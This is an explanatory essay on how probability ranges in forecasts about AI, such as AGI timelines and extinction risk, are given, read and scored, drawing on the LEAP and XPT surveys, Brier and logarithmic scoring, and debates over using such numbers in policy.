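# Probability ranges for speculative claims about AI: why they are given, how they are read and how accurate they are

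## What a probability range about AI can mean, and how forecasts are scored

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) often come as numbers, such as the year by which machines will do most human work or the percentage chance that AI will drive humanity extinct. Researchers, company founders and survey panels publish these figures, and people cite them in policy debates, although nobody can yet test most of the claims behind them. Some writers want explicit probabilities because giving a number commits a forecaster to a definite claim. Critics accept the numbers as an academic exercise but don't want governments to use them. Others would give a range wherever the evidence is too thin for a single figure. Who is right depends a good deal on what a forecaster means by a number or a range, and published statements about AI differ on this even when they look similar.

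In *Automating AI Research*, Jack Clark (2026), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, gave about a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 a leading AI model will be able to train its own successor with no human involved. He gave 30% for 2027. Both percentages concern a yes-or-no event.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, repeatedly surveys people who build or study AI through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which covers the survey of April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% probability that before 2100 most panelists will agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Assuming that this happens, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. A single person who held exactly these views would put the overall chance by 2050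 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and would reach 50% only some years later. The result is easy to misread as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2050" because the 50% applies only if the agreement comes before 2100.

The institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022. The AI experts who took part gave a median probability of 3% that AI will cause human extinction by 2100. A quarter of them gave 0.25% or less, and a quarter gave 12% or more. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* cites these quartiles as evidence that the estimates are "all over the place".

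LEAP's range of years (2039 to 2065) and the XPT's range of percentages (0.25% to 12%) both run from the 25th to the 75th percentile, but LEAP's range shows how unsure a typical expert is about a date, while the XPT's shows how much experts differ from one another. An expert who answered 12% may have been quite sure of it.

### Four kinds of range

An *interval for a quantity* gives two values and the probability that an unknown number or date will fall between them. LEAP collects such intervals on many of its questions by asking each panelist for a 25th, a 50th and a 75th percentile. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that panelists expect the outcome to fall below their 25th percentile in 25% of cases. The 25th and 75th percentiles therefore form a 50% interval. For the share of US work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030, the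 median expert's central forecast was 18% and the 25th percentile was 9%, which means a 75% chance that the share will be at least 9%.

Anyone can check intervals of this kind once the outcomes are known by counting how many contain the true value. If a forecaster has given a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain it. The check needs many forecasts. Even if each interval has exactly a 90% chance of containing the true value, a forecaster will miss five or more times out of twenty in about 4% of such runs, so three or four misses in twenty prove little. The arithmetic also assumes that the misses are independent, which is often untrue of forecasts about AI. If progress in general is faster than people expect, intervals for test scores, investment and electricity use can all miss together.

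A *probability range for an event* is a lower and an upper probability for a single yes-or-no event, such as "5% to 20%". For example, the forecasting group Sentinel gave "a 39% (20% to 55%) chance" that the United States would place more than 1,000 troops on the ground in Iran before July 2026. Sentinel also gave an interval for a quantity, the date hostilities would end if the troops went in. It estimated August 12, 2026, with an 80% interval from May 24, 2026 to June 3, 2030.

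The two look alike, but only the interval for the end of hostilities can be shown wrong by what happens. The war ends on some date, which lies either inside the interval or outside it. A deployment either happens or doesn't, and neither outcome reveals a "true" probability to check against the range of 20% to 55%. One can still gather many events that a forecaster rated at "5% to 20%" and check whether between 5% and 20% of them happened. This tests roughly where the forecaster placed the range, but not how wide it was. If 12% of the events happened, a colleague who gave each one a flat 12% would also pass the test, and so would someone who gave each one "0% to 100%".

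The meaning of a range's width depends on the forecaster. It may stand for disagreement inside a team, or for how far the forecaster expects the figure to move after another week of research. Some theorists treat the whole set of probabilities as the belief itself, which they call an imprecise probability. Sentinel's line could be read in any of these ways. A forecaster who treats the range as uncertainty about the right probability can always reduce it to an average. For example, someone who finds 5% and 20% equally plausible should bet on a single event as if its probability were 12.5%. Whether the range conveys information that the average loses is debated, as are the special scoring rules that statisticians have proposed for ranges.

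A *spread of opinion* is the difference between the estimates of several people. The XPT's 0.25% and 12% are one example. Murphy and colleagues give another, for the chance that AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems (famous unsolved questions in mathematics) by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81% and another quarter put it below 30%. Any individual expert may not hold the view "30% to 81%", and the truth does not necessarily have an even chance of lying between a group's quartiles, because people who share a mistake can agree closely. Murphy and colleagues plot percentiles across experts in several charts and warn that the lines "are not confidence intervals".

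They also measured how much such a plot leaves out. Across all questions on which panelists could express uncertainty, 51% of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and 49% from individual experts' uncertainty about their own answers. A reader who treats the spread between experts as all the uncertainty therefore misses about half of it.

A *statistical error bar* shows how much a measurement might have differed with another sample. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is the length of software task the model completes at a fixed success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that METR's estimate for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model was 3 hours and 6 minutes at 80% success. Such an estimate rests on a limited sample of tasks, and a 95% interval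 around it shows how far the figure could move as a result. The interval does not forecast what next year's models will do or measure whether the tasks resemble real work.

Surveys of forecasters have error bars too, which readers can confuse with the forecasters' own uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows 95% bootstrap intervals around the median risk estimates of XPT participants. To compute one, a statistician draws many random samples from the participants' answers, allowing repeats, takes the median of each sample, and keeps the middle 95% of those medians. The interval shrinks with more participants, even if each remains as unsure as before. A reader of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* remarked that the intervals for total extinction risk looked oddly narrow, with an upper bound only two to five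 times the lower one. Another commenter replied that the intervals are for what the median person in each group would forecast and don't include each forecaster's uncertainty.

People sometimes quote a range without saying what it represents. One commenter quotes a Sentinel estimate that puts artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, at "2028 to 2050, with a median of medians of 2039". The range could be an interval meant to contain the true date with some probability, or it could be the spread of estimates among the group's members. The quotation alone doesn't make clear which.

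### Calibration

A forecaster is *calibrated* if about 70% of the claims they rate at 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration applies to groups of forecasts, so Clark's 60% cannot be calibrated or uncalibrated by itself. It could be assessed together with a few dozen other claims that he rated at 60%.

A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and still tell readers little. Suppose 60 of 200 claims will turn out true, and a forecaster knows only this overall share (the base rate). If she answers 30% every time, she is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of the claims come true, but her answers don't help readers decide which claims to worry about. A better-informed colleague gives 90% to 50 of the claims, of which 45 come true, and 10% to the other 150, of which 15 come true. He is just as well calibrated, and his answers also show readers which claims are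 more likely to come true.

Intervals have the same weakness, because a forecaster can reach a 90% hit rate by giving nine intervals so wide that they must contain the true value and one so absurd that it cannot. Forecasting researchers therefore also use scores that reward forecasters for telling true claims from false ones.

### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The *Brier score* is the squared difference between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, averaged over all forecasts, where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The score for one forecast is (*p* − *o*)², so Clark's 60% would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 if his event happens by the end of 2028 and (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 if it doesn't.

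The *logarithmic score* is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. With natural logarithms, the 60% forecast scores ln 0.6 = −0.51 if the event happens and ln 0.4 = −0.92 if it doesn't. All scores are zero or negative, and closer to zero is better. The two rules differ most in how they treat confident errors:

| Stated probability | Brier, event happens | Brier, event fails | Logarithmic, event happens | Logarithmic, event fails |
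|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 | −0.51 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | −0.11 | −2.30 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | −0.01 | −4.61 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 | minus infinity |

The worst possible Brier score is 1, but the logarithmic score gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, and no number of good forecasts can offset it. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* notes that the forecasting website Metaculus adopted the logarithmic score for this reason.

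Under both the Brier and logarithmic rules, a forecaster expects her best score when she announces the probability she believes. If she believes that an event has probability *q* but announces *p*, her expected Brier score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which simplifies to (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Her announcement affects only the first term, which is zero when *p* = *q* and positive otherwise.

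The two calibrated forecasters from before also get different scores. The one who always answered 30% has an average Brier score of 0.21, while her better-informed colleague has 0.09.

A score on one question, however, is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. Even if Clark's 60% is exactly right, he has a 40% chance of getting the worse score. He also writes that if automated AI research has not arrived by the end of 2028, that will have revealed some fundamental deficiency in the current technology. This is a stronger conclusion than a miss on a 60% forecast strictly allows. Scoring also requires agreement on what counts as the event. Early in the essay, Clark describes a system that could "plausibly" build its own successor, and near the end he describes a frontier model that is able to train one. Two judges could disagree in 2028 about whether either had happened.

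A single outcome is little help in judging forecasts of very small probabilities. Forecasts of human extinction by 2100 can be scored only if humanity survives. In that case, a forecaster who gave 3% for extinction by AI will have a Brier score of 0.0009, and one who gave 0.38% will have 0.00001.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Some were experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology. The rest were superforecasters, people chosen by organisers for their high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a year or two. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. But her tables list 88 superforecasters who answered the questions on AI risk, so the two figures are probably swapped.

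Participants first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the organisers then merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for further debate, after which everyone submitted individual forecasts again. Teams wrote up their main arguments, and the institute offered prizes for good ones.

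For questions that reach beyond 2030, the XPT's organisers could not wait for outcomes before paying participants, so they used *reciprocal scoring*. Each participant also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and scored better the closer these predictions were to the actual answers. The method rewards insight into other people's opinions, and Hadshar says there is insufficient evidence on whether it is linked to long-range accuracy. Participants who scored well on it gave lower risks. Among the top fifth, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 0.088% for superforecasters (16 people) and 0.24% for AI experts (only five).

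These were the medians for the full groups, from Hadshar's account:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humans die within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 people left) | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

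In these results, 12% is both the AI experts' median for a catastrophe by 2100 and the upper quartile of their answers on extinction, so a reader who sees the number without its label can easily confuse the two. The superforecasters' upper quartile for extinction was 1%, below the experts' median.

Different expectations about when AGI will arrive explain only part of the gap between the groups. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI had arisen by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was about nine times the superforecasters' without that assumption and six times with it. The comparison is rough because the later survey did not define "extinction" and only about two dozen AI experts answered.

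Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that after four months of argument neither side had materially changed the other's views. They suggest that participants may have looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought. Recruitment also matters, because about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction risks is common, according to a passage of the XPT report quoted by a commenter on the institute's announcement. The 3% is the median forecast of 29 people who agreed to spend months on the subject, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The institute has since scored 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and experts and superforecasters had similar accuracy on them.

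### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

LEAP started in June 2025 and surveys its panelists every month for three years. Its 339 experts include 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry (20 of whom work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia), 68 economists and 119 AI policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public, whose answers it reweights to represent the US population. In the first three rounds, the experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey and wrote reasons for their forecasts.

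XPT forecasters gave probabilities of rare disasters, and the published ranges on those questions show how much their answers varied. LEAP covers both yes-or-no events and quantities. For quantities, each person gives their own percentiles, so the institute can later count how often the true value fell between them. Many LEAP questions also settle within a few years. The first came due at the end of 2025, so the institute can compare the accuracy of individuals and groups while the panel is still running. It also repeats questions, which lets it see how the same people change their minds.

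The AGI question is among the hardest to settle. An AI system counts as AGI only if it is on sale, outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The institute asked whether, and when, more than half of LEAP's panelists will agree that such a system exists. This gives the question a definite answer, but makes it partly a forecast about the panelists.

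### Probability words in US intelligence

LEAP and the XPT require numbers. Most people who write about uncertain events use words, and US intelligence agencies have tied theirs to numbers by rule. The ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, obliges analysts who state a likelihood to choose from two sets of terms, each with a fixed band of percentages:

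| Term | Alternative term | Band |
|---|---|---|
| almost no chance | remote | 1–5% |
| very unlikely | highly improbable | 5–20% |
| unlikely | improbable | 20–45% |
| roughly even chance | roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| likely | probable | 55–80% |
| very likely | highly probable | 80–95% |
| almost certain | nearly certain | 95–99% |

The directive strongly discourages analysts from mixing the two sets, and a report that does mix them must note that the terms mean the same thing. On this verbal probability scale, "very unlikely" means that an event has a 5% to 20% probability. An analyst who uses the phrase commits to that range without saying where in it the probability falls.

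ODNI also distinguishes likelihood, which refers to the event, from confidence, which refers to the analyst's basis for the judgement, such as the quantity and quality of the sources. An analyst may have low confidence in a judgement that something is likely, but the directive forbids stating a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. A range on its own tends to blur the two. For example, a forecaster who widens 12% to "5% to 20%" because the evidence is poor combines likelihood and confidence in one range.

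Clark's phrase "likely chance (60%+)" fits the scale, which defines "likely" as 55% to 80%. The XPT's figures for extinction fit less well. The AI experts' median of 3% falls under "almost no chance", a phrase few people would choose for a 3% risk of human extinction. The superforecasters' 0.38% is below the lowest band, so the scale has no term for it.

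## The case for giving explicit numbers

Advocates of explicit numbers argue that people who discuss the risk of an AI catastrophe already have some likelihood in mind, and that a percentage lets others see, score and dispute it. They rarely claim that anyone knows this likelihood precisely. Most of their evidence comes from foreign policy, where analysts have long preferred words to numbers and researchers have collected enough numerical forecasts to estimate what information is lost by using words.

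### Vague words

In 1961 President Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the US armed forces, to assess a plan for Cuban exiles to land at the Bay of Pigs and overthrow Fidel Castro. The chiefs privately put the chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to Kennedy only that the plan had "a fair chance of success" (Friedman, Baker et al., 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*). Brigadier General David Gray, who drafted the text, later said they had expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Kennedy took it to mean the odds were favourable. He approved the invasion, which failed, and Gray came to think his wording had contributed to the blunder.

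The story comes from a book published 18 years later, and nobody can know whether Kennedy would have cancelled the invasion if he had read "30%". *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019) retells it more cautiously, saying that Kennedy "allegedly" misread the phrase.

A better-documented case comes from Sherman Kent, who helped to write US intelligence estimates at the CIA. In 1951 he and his colleagues warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's satellite states was "a serious possibility". As Kent tells it in *Words of Estimative Probability*, a State Department official asked him what odds they had meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the sentence, and their answers ran from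 20% to 80%. They had all agreed to the same sentence without noticing that some of them thought an attack likely and others thought it unlikely. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* later reported a survey that found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents but much disagreement about other phrases.

Writers on AI risk give similar reasons for using numbers. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, is wary of calling the probability of an AI catastrophe "nonzero" because the word suggests "very small", and he puts the risk over the next 100 years at around 10%. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Joe Carlsmith estimates the probability that AI systems will seek power in unintended ways and permanently disempower humanity by 2070. He gives numbers because he thinks they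 convey his best guesses better than a phrase like "significant risk" would, but he asks readers to hold them "very lightly". A year after first releasing the report, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Readers could see that he had become more worried, whereas "significant risk" would have fitted both his old view and his new one.

### Keeping score

Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists who have run large forecasting tournaments, put more weight on accountability. In *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014), they and their colleagues point out that a claim such as "this outcome might happen" is very hard to prove wrong, because "might" can mean anything from 10% to 90%. Forecasters whose predictions fail also have standard excuses, such as saying that the event almost happened or that it will happen eventually. A probability with a deadline rules out the excuse about timing,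 though forecasters can still blame bad luck.

Experts have not always welcomed this. For a study published in 2005, Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 specialists, who cooperated only after he promised them anonymity. He and his colleagues now want rival camps to make "reputational bets" in public, in which each side states its probabilities in advance and agrees to lose some standing if the other side scores better.

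Scores also let researchers compare forecasting methods. From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, ran tournaments in which university teams forecast world events and competed for the best Brier score. The winning team, Tetlock and Mellers's Good Judgment Project, randomly assigned its volunteers to different working conditions. Tetlock and colleagues report that training improved accuracy by about 10% and that teamwork or prediction markets added roughly another 10%. Better statistical pooling of the forecasts gave a further 35% over a simple average. The researchers could not have measured these effects if the volunteers had answered "possibly" or "a fair chance".

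*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, an essay by a product manager at Metaculus, applies the argument to news coverage. It compares what journalists and politicians wrote before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on February 24, 2022, with the average forecast on Metaculus. That average was 34% on December 15, 45% on January 28 and 70% on February 11, which gives Brier scores of 0.44, 0.30 and 0.09. On January 28 President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", which nobody can score. But Al Jazeera's headline of February 9, "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine", was wrong, so a definite statement in words can be checked too. The example was also chosen after its outcome was known. A fair test of Metaculus would include questions on which its forecasters moved the wrong way.

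Tetlock and colleagues "suspect" that people who expect to be proved wrong soon will make more careful claims, and that polarised camps will then move closer together. The XPT's months of debate produced no such convergence. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because a forecaster who gives the chance of extinction by 2100 has little reason to fear being proved wrong soon. Forecasters are least accountable for distant claims like this one, which are also the claims people disagree about most.

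### Decisions need weights

Anyone who decides under uncertainty gives some weight to each possible outcome, even if they never write those weights down. Friedman and his co-authors argue that supporting a high-stakes decision logically requires believing that success is likely enough for the expected benefits to exceed the expected costs.

Suppose a precaution costs *C* and would certainly prevent a loss *L* that otherwise has probability *p*. The expected benefit is *pL*, so the precaution is worth its cost if *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. If the loss is 200 times the cost, this threshold is 0.5%, or 1% if the precaution works only half the time. A government that compares costs and benefits this way acts as if the probability is above the threshold when it adopts the precaution and below it when it declines.

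The calculation also shows when a disagreement matters. In the XPT, the median probability of extinction by AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. With a threshold of 0.5%, these forecasts would lead to opposite decisions. If the loss were 1,000 times the cost, the threshold would be 0.1% and both forecasts would favour the precaution, so a government would not need to settle which group was right.

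Ezra Karger, research director at the Forecasting Research Institute, makes the same case about politics in the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that people in congressional hearings on AI assume the risks are large enough to matter but seldom state the probability they start from. He compares the institute's surveys with those in which economists have forecast inflation since the 1960s. Inflation figures appear regularly, though, so economists soon learn how far off their forecasts were.

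Karger acknowledges that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events, and that the XPT's figures could be too high or too low. He also sees less evidence so far that forecasts from online volunteers help policymakers, who find it hard to rely on a "black box number" without an explanation. The decision argument therefore shows that a government needs some weight for each outcome, but not that a particular published estimate is good enough to use as that weight. Critics of using such numbers in policy start from this gap in the argument.

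### Finding where people differ

After the XPT, Karger's institute brought together 22 people with extreme views on AI. One group put the risk by 2100 at about 25% and the other at 0.1%. Participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project, and Karger reports that their views converged very little.

The researchers also asked for probabilities on related questions, and some of the answers were close. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI will exceed human cognitive performance in at least 95% of economically relevant domains, and the concerned group gave 88%. For the next 1,000 years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance of a very bad outcome from AI, and the concerned group gave 40%. Such outcomes included extinction, as well as the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing. Much of the dispute was therefore about how soon AI will become dangerous.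 Someone told only that one group was worried and the other was not could easily have concluded that the sceptics expected AI to remain weak or harmless.

Karger warns that the two groups may have pictured quite different systems when they gave nearly the same answer about powerful AI. The numbers also did little to settle the dispute. The researchers looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's minds, but the best question would be expected to close only about one percentage point of the 25-point gap.

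Numbers can also reveal that one person's beliefs conflict. *A case for nuanced risk assessment* imagines someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million. This person also gives a 1% chance to a huge AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise their estimate of extinction risk to one in a thousand if it happened. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk after it is one in 100,000, ten times the original estimate. The mistake would be hard to see if the person had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "more worried" instead. The example also shows how easily people who are comfortable with probabilities make mistakes with very small ones.

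Comparing two people's numbers helps only if both refer to the same event. In the interview, Karger first gives 6% and 1% as the XPT's figures for extinction from any cause, and a little later recalls the same numbers as its figures for extinction by AI.

People who work on AI risk disagree about whether to begin a discussion with an overall probability of doom, or "p(doom)". *In partial defence of p(doom)* argues that the figure is a useful way to open a discussion, because asking what someone believes leads to asking why, but acknowledges that people mean different things by the term. According to *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, would have people discuss the underlying factual questions first and arrive at a total only "at the very end".

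Carlsmith follows the order that Yudkowsky recommends. He splits his argument into premises and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true, so a critic can say which step looks too high. He admits that this method can bias the total downward, because people may hesitate to give any premise a very high probability and each added premise lowers the total. Six premises at 90% each give a total of 53%, and six at 80% give 26%. Using fewer premises may not help, because it can hide how many things have to go wrong together. Carlsmith also notes that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises are false, which makes his total a lower bound.

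### The 2018 study of precision

Many foreign policy analysts reply that percentages add only arbitrary detail to a rough judgement. Friedman and colleagues tested this with data from the Good Judgment Project. They used 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made on 380 yes-or-no questions between 2011 and 2015, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date. They included only people who had made at least 25 forecasts in a tournament year.

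All the forecasts were percentages. The researchers calculated the forecasts' Brier scores, then made the forecasts coarser and calculated the scores again. They divided the scale from 0% to 100% into bins and replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its bin. With two bins, every forecast below 50% became 25% and every forecast above 50% became 75%. This imitates phrases like "we judge", which show only whether the analyst puts the probability above or below 50%. Three bins stood for low, moderate and high confidence. The researchers also used the seven unequal bins of ODNI's scale.

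People revised their forecasts, and many people answered the same questions, so the 888,328 forecasts are not independent. Friedman and colleagues therefore calculated the percentage change in a group's score on each question and averaged over the questions. A positive percentage means that rounding made the forecasts less accurate:

| Group | Mean Brier score before rounding | Two bins | Three bins | ODNI's seven bands |
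|---|---|---|---|---|
| All forecasters | 0.153 | +31.4% | +11.8% | +0.7% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.189 | +15.0% | +5.9% | +0.5% |
| Trained people in teams | 0.136 | +48.6% | +17.8% | +0.8% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | +562.0% | +236.1% | +6.1% |

The losses for superforecasters are so large partly because they are percentages of a very good score. If a forecaster gives 2% to an event that doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.0004. Rounding the forecast to 25% raises the score to 0.0625, more than 150 times as much. A few questions like this can dominate an average. The median loss for superforecasters was 141.7% with two bins, 54.7% with three and 1.7% with ODNI's bands.

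Sorting forecasts into two or three categories clearly discards a lot of information, though the case against ODNI's seven phrases is much weaker. The loss of 0.7% is statistically significant, but on a Brier score of 0.153 it amounts to about 0.001. An ordinary forecaster would lose almost no accuracy by using the official phrases, provided that readers took each one to mean the midpoint of its band. Kennedy's reading of "a fair chance" shows how badly that assumption can fail, and the study doesn't measure such errors.

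Where the bands are placed also matters. When Friedman and colleagues used seven equal bands instead of ODNI's, the superforecasters' mean loss rose from 6.1% to 40.4%. (The later chapter by Mellers and colleagues gives 10.4%, probably by mistake.) ODNI's outermost bands are narrow, so rounding barely changes a forecast of 2%, but the lowest of the seven equal bands runs from 0% to about 14%, so 2% becomes 7%.

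Rounding sometimes improved the most extreme forecasts. For participants as a whole, rounding forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to the middle of those ranges made the mean Brier score 3.4% worse but the median 0.5% better. Under the harsher logarithmic score, it improved both the mean (by 1.1%) and the median (by 7.5%). Many participants had evidently been overconfident, and rounding moved their forecasts away from certainty. But it made superforecasters' extreme forecasts less accurate under both scores.

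In the Early Warning Project's *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, Friedman said of an earlier version of this research that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, and could reliably tell 5% from 2%. The published results support this for superforecasters but not for the typical participant.

The researchers also estimated how many categories each person could use before further detail stopped improving the score. The average superforecaster could use 11.3. Kent had once drafted an eleven-level scale but replaced it with a five-level one because he thought intelligence analysts' evidence could not justify such fine distinctions. People who had an hour of training, worked in teams or answered more questions could use more categories, while education and numeracy made no clear difference. Some of the apparent benefit of answering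 more questions may be statistical, since more forecasts make a small loss in score easier to detect.

### How far the study applies to AI

Everyone in the study answered in numbers, which the researchers compared with less precise versions of the same numbers. They did not randomly assign people to write percentages or phrases. The Early Warning Project's summary, that forecasters "are more accurate when they put a number on it", therefore goes further than the evidence. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst who picks a phrase from an official scale must already have decided roughly where the probability lies. This is plausible for ODNI's scale, but less so for someone who writes "a fair chance" without thinking of any number.

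The bigger obstacle is that participants made their forecasts an average of only 76 days before the question closed. Precision helped at both the shorter and the longer horizons in the data, but the authors say they can't draw conclusions about forecasts several years ahead. The XPT's questions about 2100 required forecasts 78 years ahead, more than 300 times the 76-day average.

Every question in the study also had to be worded precisely enough for judges to settle it. Carlsmith says his premises don't meet this standard. Tournament forecasters could also see how earlier questions had turned out and adjust, whereas someone forecasting extinction never gets useful feedback.

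Friedman and colleagues suggest that their result may extend to medicine, law and climate science, because experts in those fields often have better base rates than foreign policy analysts do. By the same reasoning, the result is harder to extend to the long-run effects of AI, for which base rates are worse. The probabilities are also smaller. On ODNI's scale, as the researchers applied it, the XPT experts' 3% and the superforecasters' 0.38% would both round to the middle of the lowest band. A rounding test of whether the difference between them carries any information would require many settled questions with probabilities that low.

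The study is therefore good evidence for giving numerical forecasts of events a few months away, and reasonable support for doing so on the LEAP questions that resolve within a year or two. The case for putting numbers on extinction by 2100 has to rest mainly on the other arguments. Readers can learn from a percentage what Carlsmith believes and compare it with what a sceptic believes, even if both are badly wrong. Friedman and colleagues treat the amount of precision a subject allows as an empirical question, and nobody yet has the data to answer it for distant AI outcomes.

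## The case against using such numbers in policy

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on AI alignment at Anthropic, wrote on X that AI has a greater than 10% chance of causing human extinction within the next decade. The L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reported his estimate alongside policymakers' efforts "from Washington to Sacramento" to write new rules for AI. Two years earlier, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that no such figure should guide those rules. They republished it in 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* because they saw no more rigour in the newer estimates. They argue that officials are used to forecasts from tested models and may assume that an extinction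 estimate has similar backing, though they don't accuse forecasters of trying to mislead anyone.

### Three ways to support a probability

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a forecaster can support a probability with the frequency of similar past events, a trusted model or personal judgement. Car insurers use the frequency of accidents among similar drivers, and their estimates might vary by 20% depending on the records they choose. Political events are harder to classify. In 2015, a forecaster could have compared a Greek exit from the euro with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced currency conversions. For extinction by AI, people have proposed comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control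 of it.

A good model can make up for a lack of past cases, as it does for asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, and extend the relationship to impacts larger than any they have seen. They can then use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. This works because the system is purely physical, whereas the risk from AI depends on future inventions and on how people govern them. Some researchers estimate when AGI will arrive by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain, but the assumption is shaky and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AGI.

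Plenty of data may not help much either when the risk depends on human behaviour. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a catalogue of over 13,000 terrorist attacks whose death tolls follow a regular statistical pattern. Extending the pattern to the whole human population gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next 50 years. titotal advises against taking this figure seriously. The pattern holds over about three orders of magnitude and the calculation extends it over seven more, so if the pattern changed slightly over that range, the answer could be a thousand times smaller.

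titotal also finds a limit to the asteroid example. Astronomers can estimate how often a large asteroid will head for Earth, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate whether people would manage to deflect it. Even here, a full estimate of extinction risk needs some judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class for AI a matter of degree.

Narayanan and Kapoor think that probability estimates for AI can rest only on judgement. They read the explanations that XPT participants gave for their forecasts and found speculation that anyone might offer, such as AI cooling the planet because computers run better in the cold. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of dangers from AI, likewise acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating p(doom). Narayanan and Kapoor don't think a forecaster's record on other questions is enough to justify relying on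 their estimates for AI. Someone who had called many elections correctly would persuade few people by announcing, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. They also argue that even a long record would not reveal a habit of overestimating rare risks.

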